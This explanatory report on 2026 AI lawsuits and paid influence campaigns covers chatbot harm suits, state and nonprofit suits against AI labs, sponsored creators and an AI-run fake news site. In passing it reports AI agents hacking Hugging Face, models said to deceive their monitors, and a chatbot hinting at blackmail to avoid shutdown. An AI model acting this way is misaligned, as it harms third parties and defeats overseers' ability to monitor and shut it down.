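Law firms that advise businesses publish free newsletters and alerts, partly to attract clients. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration* covers the Florida suit alongside a proposed rule on how employers tell staff about AI tools. Armstrong Teasdale's *'A New Wave of AI Enforcement'* (2026) advertised that one of the firm's lawyers had spoken to the press about Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI. Kelley Drye's *Kansas Attorney General's Office* (2026) announced a webinar on AI and children with two senior Kansas officials, seven months before Kansas sued OpenAI. A client who attended could learn what those officials cared about and would see that the firm knew them.

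Law firms gain business when executives fear lawsuits. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) urges every AI developer to watch the ChatGPT cases "with laser focus" and compares them to litigation over tobacco, asbestos and opioids. The danger such articles warn about is legal liability. A company worried about product claims has a reason to hire a lawyer whether or not anyone at the law firm believes AI could cause a catastrophe.

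Some of the commentary is reassuring, since defence lawyers also want to show that they can win. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites a New York case in which a judge dismissed gambling addiction claims because the state's product liability law requires physical injury. Lawyers for an AI company could make the same argument against someone who says a chatbot harmed their mental health.

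### How a complaint reaches the public first

An American civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff makes allegations that no court has tested. The complaint usually becomes public as soon as it is filed, and lawyers can write it with newspaper readers in mind. The trial may be years away, and the parties often settle before then.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued a chatbot company, its founders and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of the company's chatbots. Tech Justice Law, the nonprofit that filed the case in 2024, describes it in *Ensuring AI Safety* as the first wrongful death case of its kind. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claims about defective design and failure to warn go forward, and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

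Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. According to the National Law Review article, she treated the chatbot as a product, which matters because product liability law doesn't normally cover services. The defence lawyers writing for Mondaq say that question stayed open. She was ruling only on whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true, so even a favourable ruling would have left the facts undecided. The parties then settled, so the best-known case about a chatbot and a child's death ended without a finding on whether the chatbot caused it.

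*Raine v. OpenAI* is also some way from a finding. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, say that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide and failed to disengage when he was in crisis. In early 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated their case with 11 others, which organises the litigation without judging its merits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' own motion, which covered eight of the cases. Five concerned deaths, at ages 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, and only two of the eight involved minors. Coverage that presents the litigation as mainly about children overlooks most of these cases.

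A ruling can also sound more important than it is. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let a lawsuit proceed over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and then himself. The judge decided only that the case could run alongside another in state court. The law firm Edelson represented the mother's estate, and Hagens Berman, another firm, filed for the son's estate about three weeks later.

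Lawyers also use complaints to describe a company's motives. Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026, founded a firm that sued OpenAI in March on behalf of a woman who says ChatGPT caused her severe psychiatric injuries. New Jersey Globe's *Platkin firm sues OpenAI after chat program allegedly drove woman to delusions* quotes the plaintiff's allegation that the defendants were "waging a PR campaign to mislead the public". Readers in March had only the accusation, though internal documents may eventually support it.

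### What a contingency fee rewards

Plaintiffs' firms often work for a contingency fee, so they take a percentage of what the client recovers and get nothing if the case fails. States hire private firms on the same terms. Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025) found that Edelson typically charges states 20%. The firm received $1.9 million of a $9.5 million settlement between Google and the District of Columbia. Norton Rose Fulbright could earn up to $371 million, about 27% of a Texas settlement with Google that didn't require the company to change its business practices.

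Contingency fees encourage firms to look for harms that a court can price. Suppose a state hires a firm for 20% of any settlement and the AI company settles for $100 million. The firm earns $20 million. If the company instead agrees to stop training a dangerous model and pays nothing, the firm earns nothing, unless its contract or a statute provides for a separate fee. A family that has lost a child can claim damages now, but the possibility of human extinction doesn't produce a settlement that a firm could share. Firms paid this way therefore have more reason to pursue claims about injury and deception than claims about catastrophe.

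Private firms may also choose which cases states bring. Douglas Gansler, a former Maryland attorney general, told Bloomberg that firms "always shop cases to the AGs". Reuters' *State attorney general actions* (2023) reports that a firm may approach an attorney general with a new legal claim that suits the official's political goals. States reply that they need the help. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, said his consumer team has six or seven lawyers on any given day.

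One document connects this practice to the suits against OpenAI. In *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), a letter dated 29 April, the Iowa Attorney General's office asked permission to hire the firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on a contingent fee to investigate OpenAI and perhaps sue it. The office expected the case to be new, complex and a great deal of work, and said an ordinary procurement process wasn't feasible. The letter doesn't show whether the state approved the request, and there is no public evidence that the other seven states in October's group hired firms on similar terms.

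Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, had not always favoured such contracts. She and Kris Kobach of Kansas had earlier ended arrangements with the injury firm Morgan & Morgan, according to the Institute for Legal Reform's *State AGs Cut Ties with Contingency-Fee Lawyers*. The institute is part of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, so it has reasons to dislike contingency fees.

### Eight states and a borrowed sentence

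On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state's courts. The states' attorneys general, who come from both parties, say the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, encourages self-harm and helps users plan violence. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users and would keep improving them.

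Bird explained in HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) that separate suits let each state use its own consumer law. Kobach said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 bills hadn't received a committee vote. Both are ordinary reasons for a state to sue, and neither depends on who pays its lawyers.

The suits still show how an unproven allegation can spread. Iowa's petition cites lawsuits by parents whose claims no court has decided. In June, Florida's attorney general wrote that "mass shooters have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. Iowa's petition then used the first half of that phrase, as quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). Texas sued later in October,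 and its announcement in The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) repeats Florida's list of harms almost word for word, with "feigns human compassion" changed to "fakes human compassion".

Lawyers often copy useful wording, and the alleged harms may be real. But someone who hears the same accusation from three states could easily assume that three investigations each confirmed it.

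### Legal nonprofits

Tech Justice Law brings cases like Garcia's and comments on such cases. Its policy counsel wrote *June 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Dinçer, 2025), which covers copyright, privacy and fake intimate images, and states her affiliation at the top. The group uses "AI safety" for products that are safe by design, subject to oversight and transparent to users. This is much closer to ordinary consumer protection than to the AI safety field's worries about losing control of AI.

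The Institute for Law and AI is closer to the AI safety field. It does legal research on advanced AI and has received grants from Open Philanthropy. It began as the Legal Priorities Project, and under that name it published a research agenda that drew on longtermism. The institute depends on donors who think its questions are important, rather than on settlements or corporate clients. As with any other safety group, its funding therefore raises the question of whether donors influence its views or choose to fund it because they already share them.

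### The suits about losing control

On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Public Citizen is the consumer group that published the count of AI lobbyists, and Heat Initiative campaigns on child safety. Nagle writes in *Just the Docs* that the plaintiffs want an immediate order against building or deploying systems more capable than the companies' current best, and a ban on AI systems directing AI research by themselves.

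The case rests on a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law:

1. The law prohibits unlawful business practices, so a plaintiff can use a breach of another law as the basis for a claim.
2. The nonprofits say the companies are creating a public nuisance by developing systems they can't reliably control, which endangers public health and interferes with property such as computer systems.
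3. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.
4. If a judge accepts all this, the court can order the companies to stop the practice.

The companies can contest each step. They can say that the groups chose to spend their money this way, that earlier incidents don't justify stopping all future development, or that Congress should decide such a large question. They could also point out that a freeze on five American companies wouldn't bind anyone else. The groups would answer that a court shouldn't have to wait for a disaster before acting.

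Platkin filed this suit as well, so the same lawyer is arguing both that a chatbot injured one woman and that advanced AI could kill everyone. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development* quotes him telling reporters that companies must "match their rhetoric with action". The plaintiffs didn't disclose in that announcement who is paying his firm. A donor, the plaintiffs' own budgets or a possible court award of fees would each create a different incentive.

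Four days later, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July hack of Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta also accused the company of developing models that deceive their monitors. OpenAI objected that Bonta had singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

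| Suit | Main harm alleged | What the plaintiffs want | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, 2024 | A teenager's suicide | Damages | Settled before a decision on the merits |
| *Raine* and 11 coordinated cases | Suicide, delusions and other psychological harm | Damages and safer design | Coordinated in early 2026; no finding on the merits by June |
| Florida, June 2026 | Deception, violence and harm to minors | Limits on marketing and children's data; later, outside oversight of new models | September motion still pending in mid-November |
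| Eight states, October 2026 | Deception, self-harm, violence and harm to minors | Penalties, changes to ChatGPT, and no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned | No ruling reported |
| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Loss of control, cyberattacks and bioweapons | A freeze on more capable models | No ruling reported |
| California, November 2026 | Loss of control and cyberattacks | Changes in practice and surrender of profits | No ruling reported |

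Nearly all of this litigation is American, although TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting.

Until the summer of 2026, lawyers mostly talked about defective products, deception and people whom chatbots had harmed. Iowa's April letter also mentions unfair and deceptive products, but not loss of control. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* is an exception. It explains a Hawaii litigant's earlier suit over advanced AI. After the July hack, Bird led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI, and by October her state and seven others wanted a bar on self-improving models. The timing suggests the hack brought loss of control into the states' cases.

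### When OpenAI subpoenaed its critics

OpenAI has also used legal process against advocates. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its restructuring, it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, which had campaigned for California's SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former employees. He said OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics.

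Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that the company wanted to know who was funding such groups. That is a legitimate question in a dispute over hidden interests, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode and said the group had refused to hand over documents. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the company's conduct. There is no public evidence that Musk was directing Encode.

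A subpoena can discourage criticism even if the recipient never hands over a document. A group with a handful of staff must find a lawyer, search its records and wonder whether its next statement will bring another demand, while OpenAI can easily afford the same legal work.

### Do lawyers influence the field's claims?

No published evidence shows that outside law firms have set the field's research agenda or supplied its predictions of catastrophe. Researchers were discussing loss of control long before anyone filed these suits, and the lawyers have borrowed from them. For example, the eight states used the field's vocabulary when they demanded models "aligned" with human values. Lawyers can still make a claim more prominent, because reporters who might ignore another research paper will cover a lawsuit that asks a judge to stop five companies.

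The evidence for influence inside companies is better, though still thin. The former OpenAI employee who described colleagues avoiding certain projects said legal staff were among those who reviewed papers before publication, and in that account the lawyers helped to quieten warnings.

The November suit could add to that pressure. Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) recalls Dario Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs use warnings by him and other executives to argue that the companies knew what they were risking. If that argument succeeds, the companies' lawyers will have good reason to tell executives to stop giving such estimates, even if the executives still believe them.

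## Are influencers, journalists and grassroots groups paid to carry the message?

Both sides of the dispute over AI pay people who already have an audience. Safety groups have sponsored YouTube videos, housed content creators in Berkeley for a month and helped pay reporters' salaries. On the industry's side, a nonprofit with ties to AI investors offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video, and more than 80 accounts on X probably took money to share articles that mostly suited AI companies.

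How much the payer controls depends on the arrangement. For a sponsored video, a group or its marketing agency sends the creator a brief, ranging from a list of points to a full script, and the creator publishes the result to an audience that follows them for other subjects, such as cooking or science. A creator fellowship pays for a creator's time rather than a particular video. Its organisers choose who takes part and whom they meet, and may set a quota of posts about AI, but the fellows decide what to film. For a funded reporting post, a charity pays some or all of a journalist's salary, much as Horizon pays people who work for senators, while newsroom editors assign and check the stories.

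US law requires little disclosure of these payments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that no federal rule makes influencers disclose payments for political support on social media, that only a few states have such rules, and that some campaigns ask creators to hide the payment. Viewers can search a candidate's finance reports, but there may be no such report if a nonprofit pays for videos about AI in general and backs no candidate.

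### Sponsored videos and creator fellowships on the safety side

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has drawn far more views by paying other YouTube channels than through its own. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours instead makes its own YouTube channel, AI in Context, which gets millions of views.

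These counts come without fees, so they don't give a cost per view, which would be a poor measure of attention anyway. In an invented example, $5,000 buys 500,000 views of a clip that people watch for six seconds on average, and another $5,000 buys 100,000 views of an episode that they watch for eight minutes. The clip costs one cent per view and the episode five cents, but each minute watched costs ten cents for the clip and about 0.6 cents for the episode. A sponsor might therefore prefer a long science programme to a viral clip.

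Green doesn't share his sponsor's fears. He said in a statement that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wanted viewers to hear a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with guests including critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The sponsor paid for a place on a channel that viewers trust, evidently without changing Green's opinion, but some viewers may have taken the episode as a sign that he was worried too.

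The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has funded 30 projects since 2025 to develop videos and other content. Its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month, enough for 20 videos at the price the industry's agency offered. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, required fellows to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society. It did not dictate their conclusions. They could cover human extinction or automation at work, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about jobs.

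In July 2026, nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, joined a looser experiment at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue where the rationality community gathers. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, named after the camp, reports that fellows lived there rent-free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. The videos could be about anything, as long as they weren't "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most established organisations working on existential risk from AI, paid for part of the camp.

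The organisers tried hard to convince fellows that they didn't have to mention AI. They hoped that some fellows would become famous, keep in touch and be available if the movement ever needed them. One organiser, a MIRI employee who goes by keltan, also hoped the camp would produce more views per dollar than ordinary advertising, but the organisers had not yet done a full review when Transformer's article appeared. One of the camp's biggest successes, with over 6 million views, debunked misinformation about how much water data centres use, which if anything helps the AI industry.

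But the Transformer reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and saw none that argued against taking existential risk seriously. Ronny Fernandez, a co-founder, said he would encourage anyone who wanted to make one, though he had worried that fellows would feel some incentive to agree with the camp's organizers. Selection could partly explain the absence of such videos, since Fernandez and his co-founder, the writer Aella, made nearly all the admissions decisions, and nearly every fellow the reporter asked had applied because of Aella.

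Avalon Warren's feed suggests that the camp, where someone else paid her rent, also changed what she posted about. Warren, who has over 1.3 million followers, posted mostly about hair, makeup and fashion before the camp. Near its end, she posted about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The attack was real news, and her feed doesn't suggest that anyone told her what to think about it.

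When applications opened, Marc Andreessen called the people behind such projects a "lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His own firm had finished an eight-week course for content creators a couple of weeks earlier, and he is a major donor to Leading the Future, whose nonprofit arm does not disclose its donors. Most of the fellows were unbothered when Transformer put the astroturfing charge to them. "That does fit the technical definition. Like, sure," said one, Camden. He conceded too much, because astroturfing requires pretending to be spontaneous, and this camp recruited through a public website. Still, someone who saw a single video on TikTok wouldn't know about the free housing unless the creator mentioned it.

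Viewers, as well as donors, reward alarm. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety called Species, told the Frame fellows about a video that had flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot hinted at blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. The detail may be accurate, but the title gives it more prominence than the researchers did. Viewers and YouTube's recommendations would have rewarded the change even if no foundation had funded AI safety.

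### Reporters whose salaries come from a charity

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains journalists and pays for them to work at major newsrooms. It also publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Transformer mentions the connection to Tarbell's fellowship in its article on the creator camp, so readers can consider it when reading its reporting on a rival scheme.

The Dossier complained in 2026 that an NBC News reporter whose salary was funded by Tarbell had written a sympathetic article about Humans First, which it accuses of being a front for effective altruists. A reporter who hopes to stay in this line of work does have a reason not to annoy the movement whose donors support it, even if nobody at Tarbell ever mentions a story.

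The Dossier's own account of the NBC article weakens the case that donors influenced it. The Dossier says NBC confirmed its core findings, including that staff at the Center for AI Safety had founded Humans First and that the center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient. A reporter protecting the donors could have left those facts out. The Dossier objects to the framing, which is a matter of judgement, and offers no evidence that Tarbell or its funders saw the article before publication or asked for changes.

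The main protection in such schemes is the newsroom's control over what its reporter covers and how its editors handle the copy. That control doesn't stop funders from shaping coverage through their choice of which subjects to fund. Suppose a newspaper can afford one technology reporter and a charity offers a second who will cover only AI. Even if every story were accurate, the paper would publish more about AI than it would have chosen to, and perhaps less about a subject that no charity funds. Comparing how funded and unfunded reporters at the same newsrooms cover safety groups would help show whether the money affects the tone of coverage as well as the amount.

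### Humans First

In March 2026 dozens of New Yorkers met in a church hall to oppose the way large technology companies were pushing AI on the country. The Humans First meeting brought together political opponents. Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, represented Trump's supporters, while Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group hostile to Trump. A month later Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". Its new leader was Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally beside the White House on 6 January 2021.

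The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traced Humans First to a project that the Center for AI Safety had set up. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, accused effective altruists of changing "the wrapper on a product" to sell regulation to conservatives. David Sacks shared The Dossier's investigation and called Humans First "a censorship power play". According to The Dossier, his post had more than 21 million views and Elon Musk shared it. Views on X and YouTube aren't strictly comparable, but one free post by a White House official seems to have drawn far more views than anything ControlAI paid for.

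Kremer answered that Moskovitz hadn't given money to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First had already separated from the center when she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she told the Washington Examiner. She was raising money herself. She said reports of chatbots manipulating children had drawn her to the issue.

Her answer and the accusation can both be largely true. If staff at a donor-funded nonprofit set up a group that calls itself grassroots, the name is misleading about the group's origin, but that doesn't make its current leaders anyone's employees. In her announcement, Kremer complained that the billionaires who had thrown Trump off social media now wanted a free hand with AI, a complaint effective altruists rarely make. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed the group's letter in May asking the president to examine and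 approve the most powerful models before release. The policy suits the safety field, but many of Trump's supporters already wanted tighter rules. A list of the group's donors since the separation would show how independent it has become.

### Irreplaceable

Ornstein went on to a second campaign, Irreplaceable, which launched on 28 August 2026 and calls for AI development to be paused and placed under public control. Its staff include veterans of Sunrise and the climate group 350.org. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the campaign offered organisers $2,000 a week to prepare student walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. Each organiser would cover about a dozen large campuses, contact potential recruits in bulk, seek political partners and run a programme for digital creators. The pay would come to $104,000 over a full year, almost exactly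 what Horizon pays most of its fellows.

Protos, a cryptocurrency news site, links the campaign to the Center for AI Safety in two ways. The Atlantic had identified Ornstein as working for both organisations at once. The day before the launch, the founder of an AI safety fellowship introduced him to the effective altruism community as an Irreplaceable strategist and said the campaign had originated at the center. Irreplaceable's privacy page names an Education Fund and an Action Fund but no donors. Protos quotes a sceptic who called the campaign astroturfing but includes no reply from Irreplaceable. It also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried's crimes, which are irrelevant to who pays for a student walkout in 2026.

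Paying organisers doesn't make a protest fake. Trade unions and political parties employ organisers too, and Protos offers no evidence that anyone paid students to walk out. It would be stronger evidence that the protest was fake if few students came without heavy prompting, or if they lost interest when the organisers' contracts ended.

The secrecy about donors is harder to defend. Irreplaceable campaigns for public control of AI but doesn't let the public see who funds it, and its Education Fund has since become the first-named plaintiff in November's suit to freeze new models. The Center for AI Safety's role in both campaigns also matters for judging how broad the opposition to AI is. The campaigns may each have real supporters, but both started with people from one nonprofit. A senator who hears from conservative mothers in May and student protesters in October may mistake them for two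 unrelated movements that reached the same conclusion.

### Build American AI's scripts

In spring 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, was paying influencers through a marketing agency called SM4. According to the newsletter Obsolete, which quotes her article, the offer was $5,000 per TikTok video for spreading the message that China's technological rise is a threat. An SM4 employee said the goal was to subtly shift public debate.

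IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, another account of Lorenz's findings, describes a campaign with two phases. At first, influencers posted about family routines or personal productivity and spoke well of American AI. One stood outdoors in front of an American flag and explained how AI helped her day to day. Later, the agency encouraged creators to say that China's progress endangered American jobs, data privacy and national security. They could say this while cooking or looking after children.

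Build American AI sought creators whose followers might distrust a message from the technology industry. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, highlighted Lorenz's finding that the campaign wanted "left-of-center" creators with audiences interested in "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" content. A Republican operative answered WIRED's questions about the campaign. *The Influence Machine* quotes a sample script that ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

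Some of the posts were labeled as ads but didn't always make clear where the money came from. A viewer who sees "ad" on a video about planning family meals with a chatbot will probably assume that a software company wants to sell her a subscription. She has no reason to suspect that the money came from a political nonprofit whose allies are spending millions on congressional races.

The message isn't obviously false. Many national security officials worry about Chinese AI, and supporters of the campaign's position say the competition is real. The bigger problem with Build American AI's campaign is independence, because a parenting influencer who needs a script to talk about China would probably not have raised the subject without the fee. Some creators turned the work down, saying they were uncomfortable with the focus on China and with turning lifestyle videos into political messages. Their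 refusals suggest that other creators could also recognize the offer as paid political messaging.

### Conservative influencers and Nvidia's chips

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies, has done most of the research into hidden campaigns that favour the industry. It publishes its findings under the name Model Republic. Its methods have improved considerably during 2026.

In January about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to let Congress review sales of advanced chips to America's adversaries. They began the day after Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* found that seven accounts said the bill would "strip" Trump of power, or used a close variation. Two made the same odd typing error, with a lower-case L in place of the capital I in "AI". Several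 blamed Democrats, though the bill's sponsor and all its co-sponsors were Republicans.

The shared error is good evidence that at least two people copied from the same text. It isn't evidence of payment, since a friend or political ally could have shared the text without paying anyone, as Model Republic admitted. Several of the accounts had apparently joined earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservatives to post. Laura Loomer, one of the best known of the dozen, has strongly denied taking money for her posts.

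The Midas Project had better evidence by November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November, found that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" taken money over more than a year to share articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. Some articles defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* and Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* describe how the investigators reached that conclusion.

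1. The investigators looked for posts on X with shortened links to articles.
2. They followed the links and found that many passed through an intermediary website, mycreator.studio, on the way. The site recorded which creator had posted each link and for which campaign.
3. They connected this tracking system to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. WIRED had previously reported that Urban Legend pays creators for each click or action.
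4. They inferred that creators who posted such links were probably earning money from them.

A personal tracking link is much better evidence of payment than similar wording, because a marketing company has little reason to count the clicks of someone it isn't going to pay. The investigators found more than 8,000 posts with these links and about 6,000 more with other identifiable campaign links. Most of the 8,000 had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen campaigns did. The participants had about 14 million followers in total, though this probably counts people once for each participant they follow, and many followers will never have seen the posts.

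The investigators know less about who supplied the money. One post was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit linked to David Sacks that also keeps its donors secret. TechRadar reports that the Midas Project couldn't establish that either group had paid for every campaign, and found no conclusive evidence against Nvidia. The two nonprofits, Nvidia and Urban Legend did not respond to requests for comment.

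After the Midas Project contacted Urban Legend, the influencers' new links began passing through a different domain. Cybernews calls this an attempt to cover its tracks. That may be right, but any company might change its system after learning that outsiders could read its clients' campaigns. Cybernews also wrote that "a couple of AI industry dark-money groups paid them all". This states as fact that two named organisations paid the influencers, when the payment is only probable and its source is uncertain.

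The industry's paid messages about China differ. Build American AI's creators warned that China's progress in AI was a danger to Americans, while many of the accounts using Urban Legend's links praised a decision to sell China better AI chips. Those accounts said the sales would keep American chips dominant, so a person could believe both messages. But the messages serve different businesses. AI developers benefit from fear of a Chinese rival because it helps them argue against regulation, whereas Nvidia wants to sell chips to China.

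Some of Nvidia's apparent supporters were fake accounts. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, from 10 November, traced thousands of posts in favour of Nvidia and its then chief executive to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Followers of a paid influencer can at least ask a real person about the money.

### A news site without reporters

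In April 2026, a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode, the nonprofit that OpenAI had subpoenaed. Chen wanted a written interview about a Tennessee AI bill for a site called The Wire by Acutus. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly software.

Acutus had published 94 articles in under four months, with no bylines or named editors. An AI text detector classified 69% of them as wholly machine-written and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but Johnston also had the site's public code, which contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", a field for questions an "AI interviewer" should ask, and a record of each article's automated review. The median time between a review's first and last corrections was 44 seconds. The automated review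 marked 42 articles as needing revision, but someone published them anyway.

The evidence about who ran Acutus is weaker. Only four posts on X had linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, head of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Some Acutus articles helped Novus's clients, and one quoted Hynes as an expert. One of the clients Novus lists is Targeted Victory, the Republican consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future.

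From this Johnston inferred that OpenAI's allies might be paying for the site, and he wrote in his headline that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it". The client list shows only that Targeted Victory had hired Novus for something. About 15% of the articles were about AI, and the rest covered drug prices, cryptocurrency, Senate races and other subjects, so Novus could have had many customers for such a site or none. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the connection "not a smoking gun". Others were less careful. The Tech Oversight Project announced that the Midas Project had exposed Leading the Future as being "behind" the site, and Obsolete wrote that Johnston had caught Build American AI paying the contractor, though his article documents no such payment.

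The fake newspaper Acutus failed as propaganda, but it could still do harm without readers. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) notes that it had almost no readers and stopped publishing once the story broke, and that both OpenAI and Leading the Future distanced themselves from it. When John Sherman, a safety advocate, suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood AI's dangers, Acutus wrote to the clients of his video company and asked whether they would go on working with him. Clients who received the email could not have known that Acutus had no reporters.

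The Midas Project has interests of its own. It campaigns for more openness from AI companies, and Johnston writes that an anonymous account belonging to the same political machine has targeted him personally. One reader who admired the Acutus investigation asked Model Republic to say who writes and funds it. Readers can check the best findings themselves, because anyone can inspect a public website's code or follow a tracking link, and the Midas Project has published its data on the influencers. The Dossier and Protos have concentrated on the safety groups, so a reader who follows only one set of investigators will learn mostly about one side's hidden money.

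### The disclosure test, campaign by campaign

A viewer needs to know who paid, whether a particular post is part of the deal, and whether the words are the creator's own. In the table, "not reported" means that published accounts don't settle the point, so it doesn't count as a failure. It appears more often for the safety groups, partly because nobody has traced their creators' links as the Midas Project traced Urban Legend's.

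| Campaign | Payer named? | Posts labelled? | Script supplied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's YouTube deals | Yes; ControlAI discusses them openly | Not reported | Not reported |
| Future of Life Institute's creator grants | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Frame Fellowship | Programme is public; donors not reported | Not reported | No script reported; 60% of output had to be about AI |
| Plz Don't Kill Us | In part; MIRI is one funder | Not reported | No; fellows chose their topics |
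| Tarbell's reporting posts | Tarbell is public; practice in each newsroom not reported | Not reported | No evidence of one |
| Humans First | Current donors not reported; its leader denies taking Moskovitz's money | Does not apply | Not reported |
| Irreplaceable | No | Does not apply | Not reported |
| Build American AI's lifestyle videos | Not always | Some were | Yes |
| Posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act | Payment unproven | No | Shared wording suggests a common text |
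| Posts with Urban Legend links | Rarely; one named Build American AI | Mostly not | Not reported, but some wording matched |
| Acutus | No | No; it claimed to be independent journalism | Operators gave the software background and questions |

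## Are warnings of danger a form of marketing for AI companies?

AI companies also warn about AI in their own name, without anyone paying them to. In the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic says its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the share sale still raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

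Critics who call such warnings a sales technique have at least three techniques in mind.

| Mechanism | How a warning would pay | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | A product that could end the world must be powerful, so people want it | The company warns when it has something to sell, and outsiders find the danger exaggerated | Outsiders confirm the danger, or the warning costs the company sales |
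| Capture | Rules written around extreme risk cost more than small rivals can afford | The company lobbies for rules that small firms must follow too | It asks for exemptions for small firms, or opposes strict rules |
| Diversion | Officials who worry about the distant future have less time for harms a company could answer for now | Investigations and laws on present harms become rarer or weaker | The warnings attract investigations, or plaintiffs use them as evidence |

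All three could work even if the danger is real and the executives believe in it.

### Diversion from present liability

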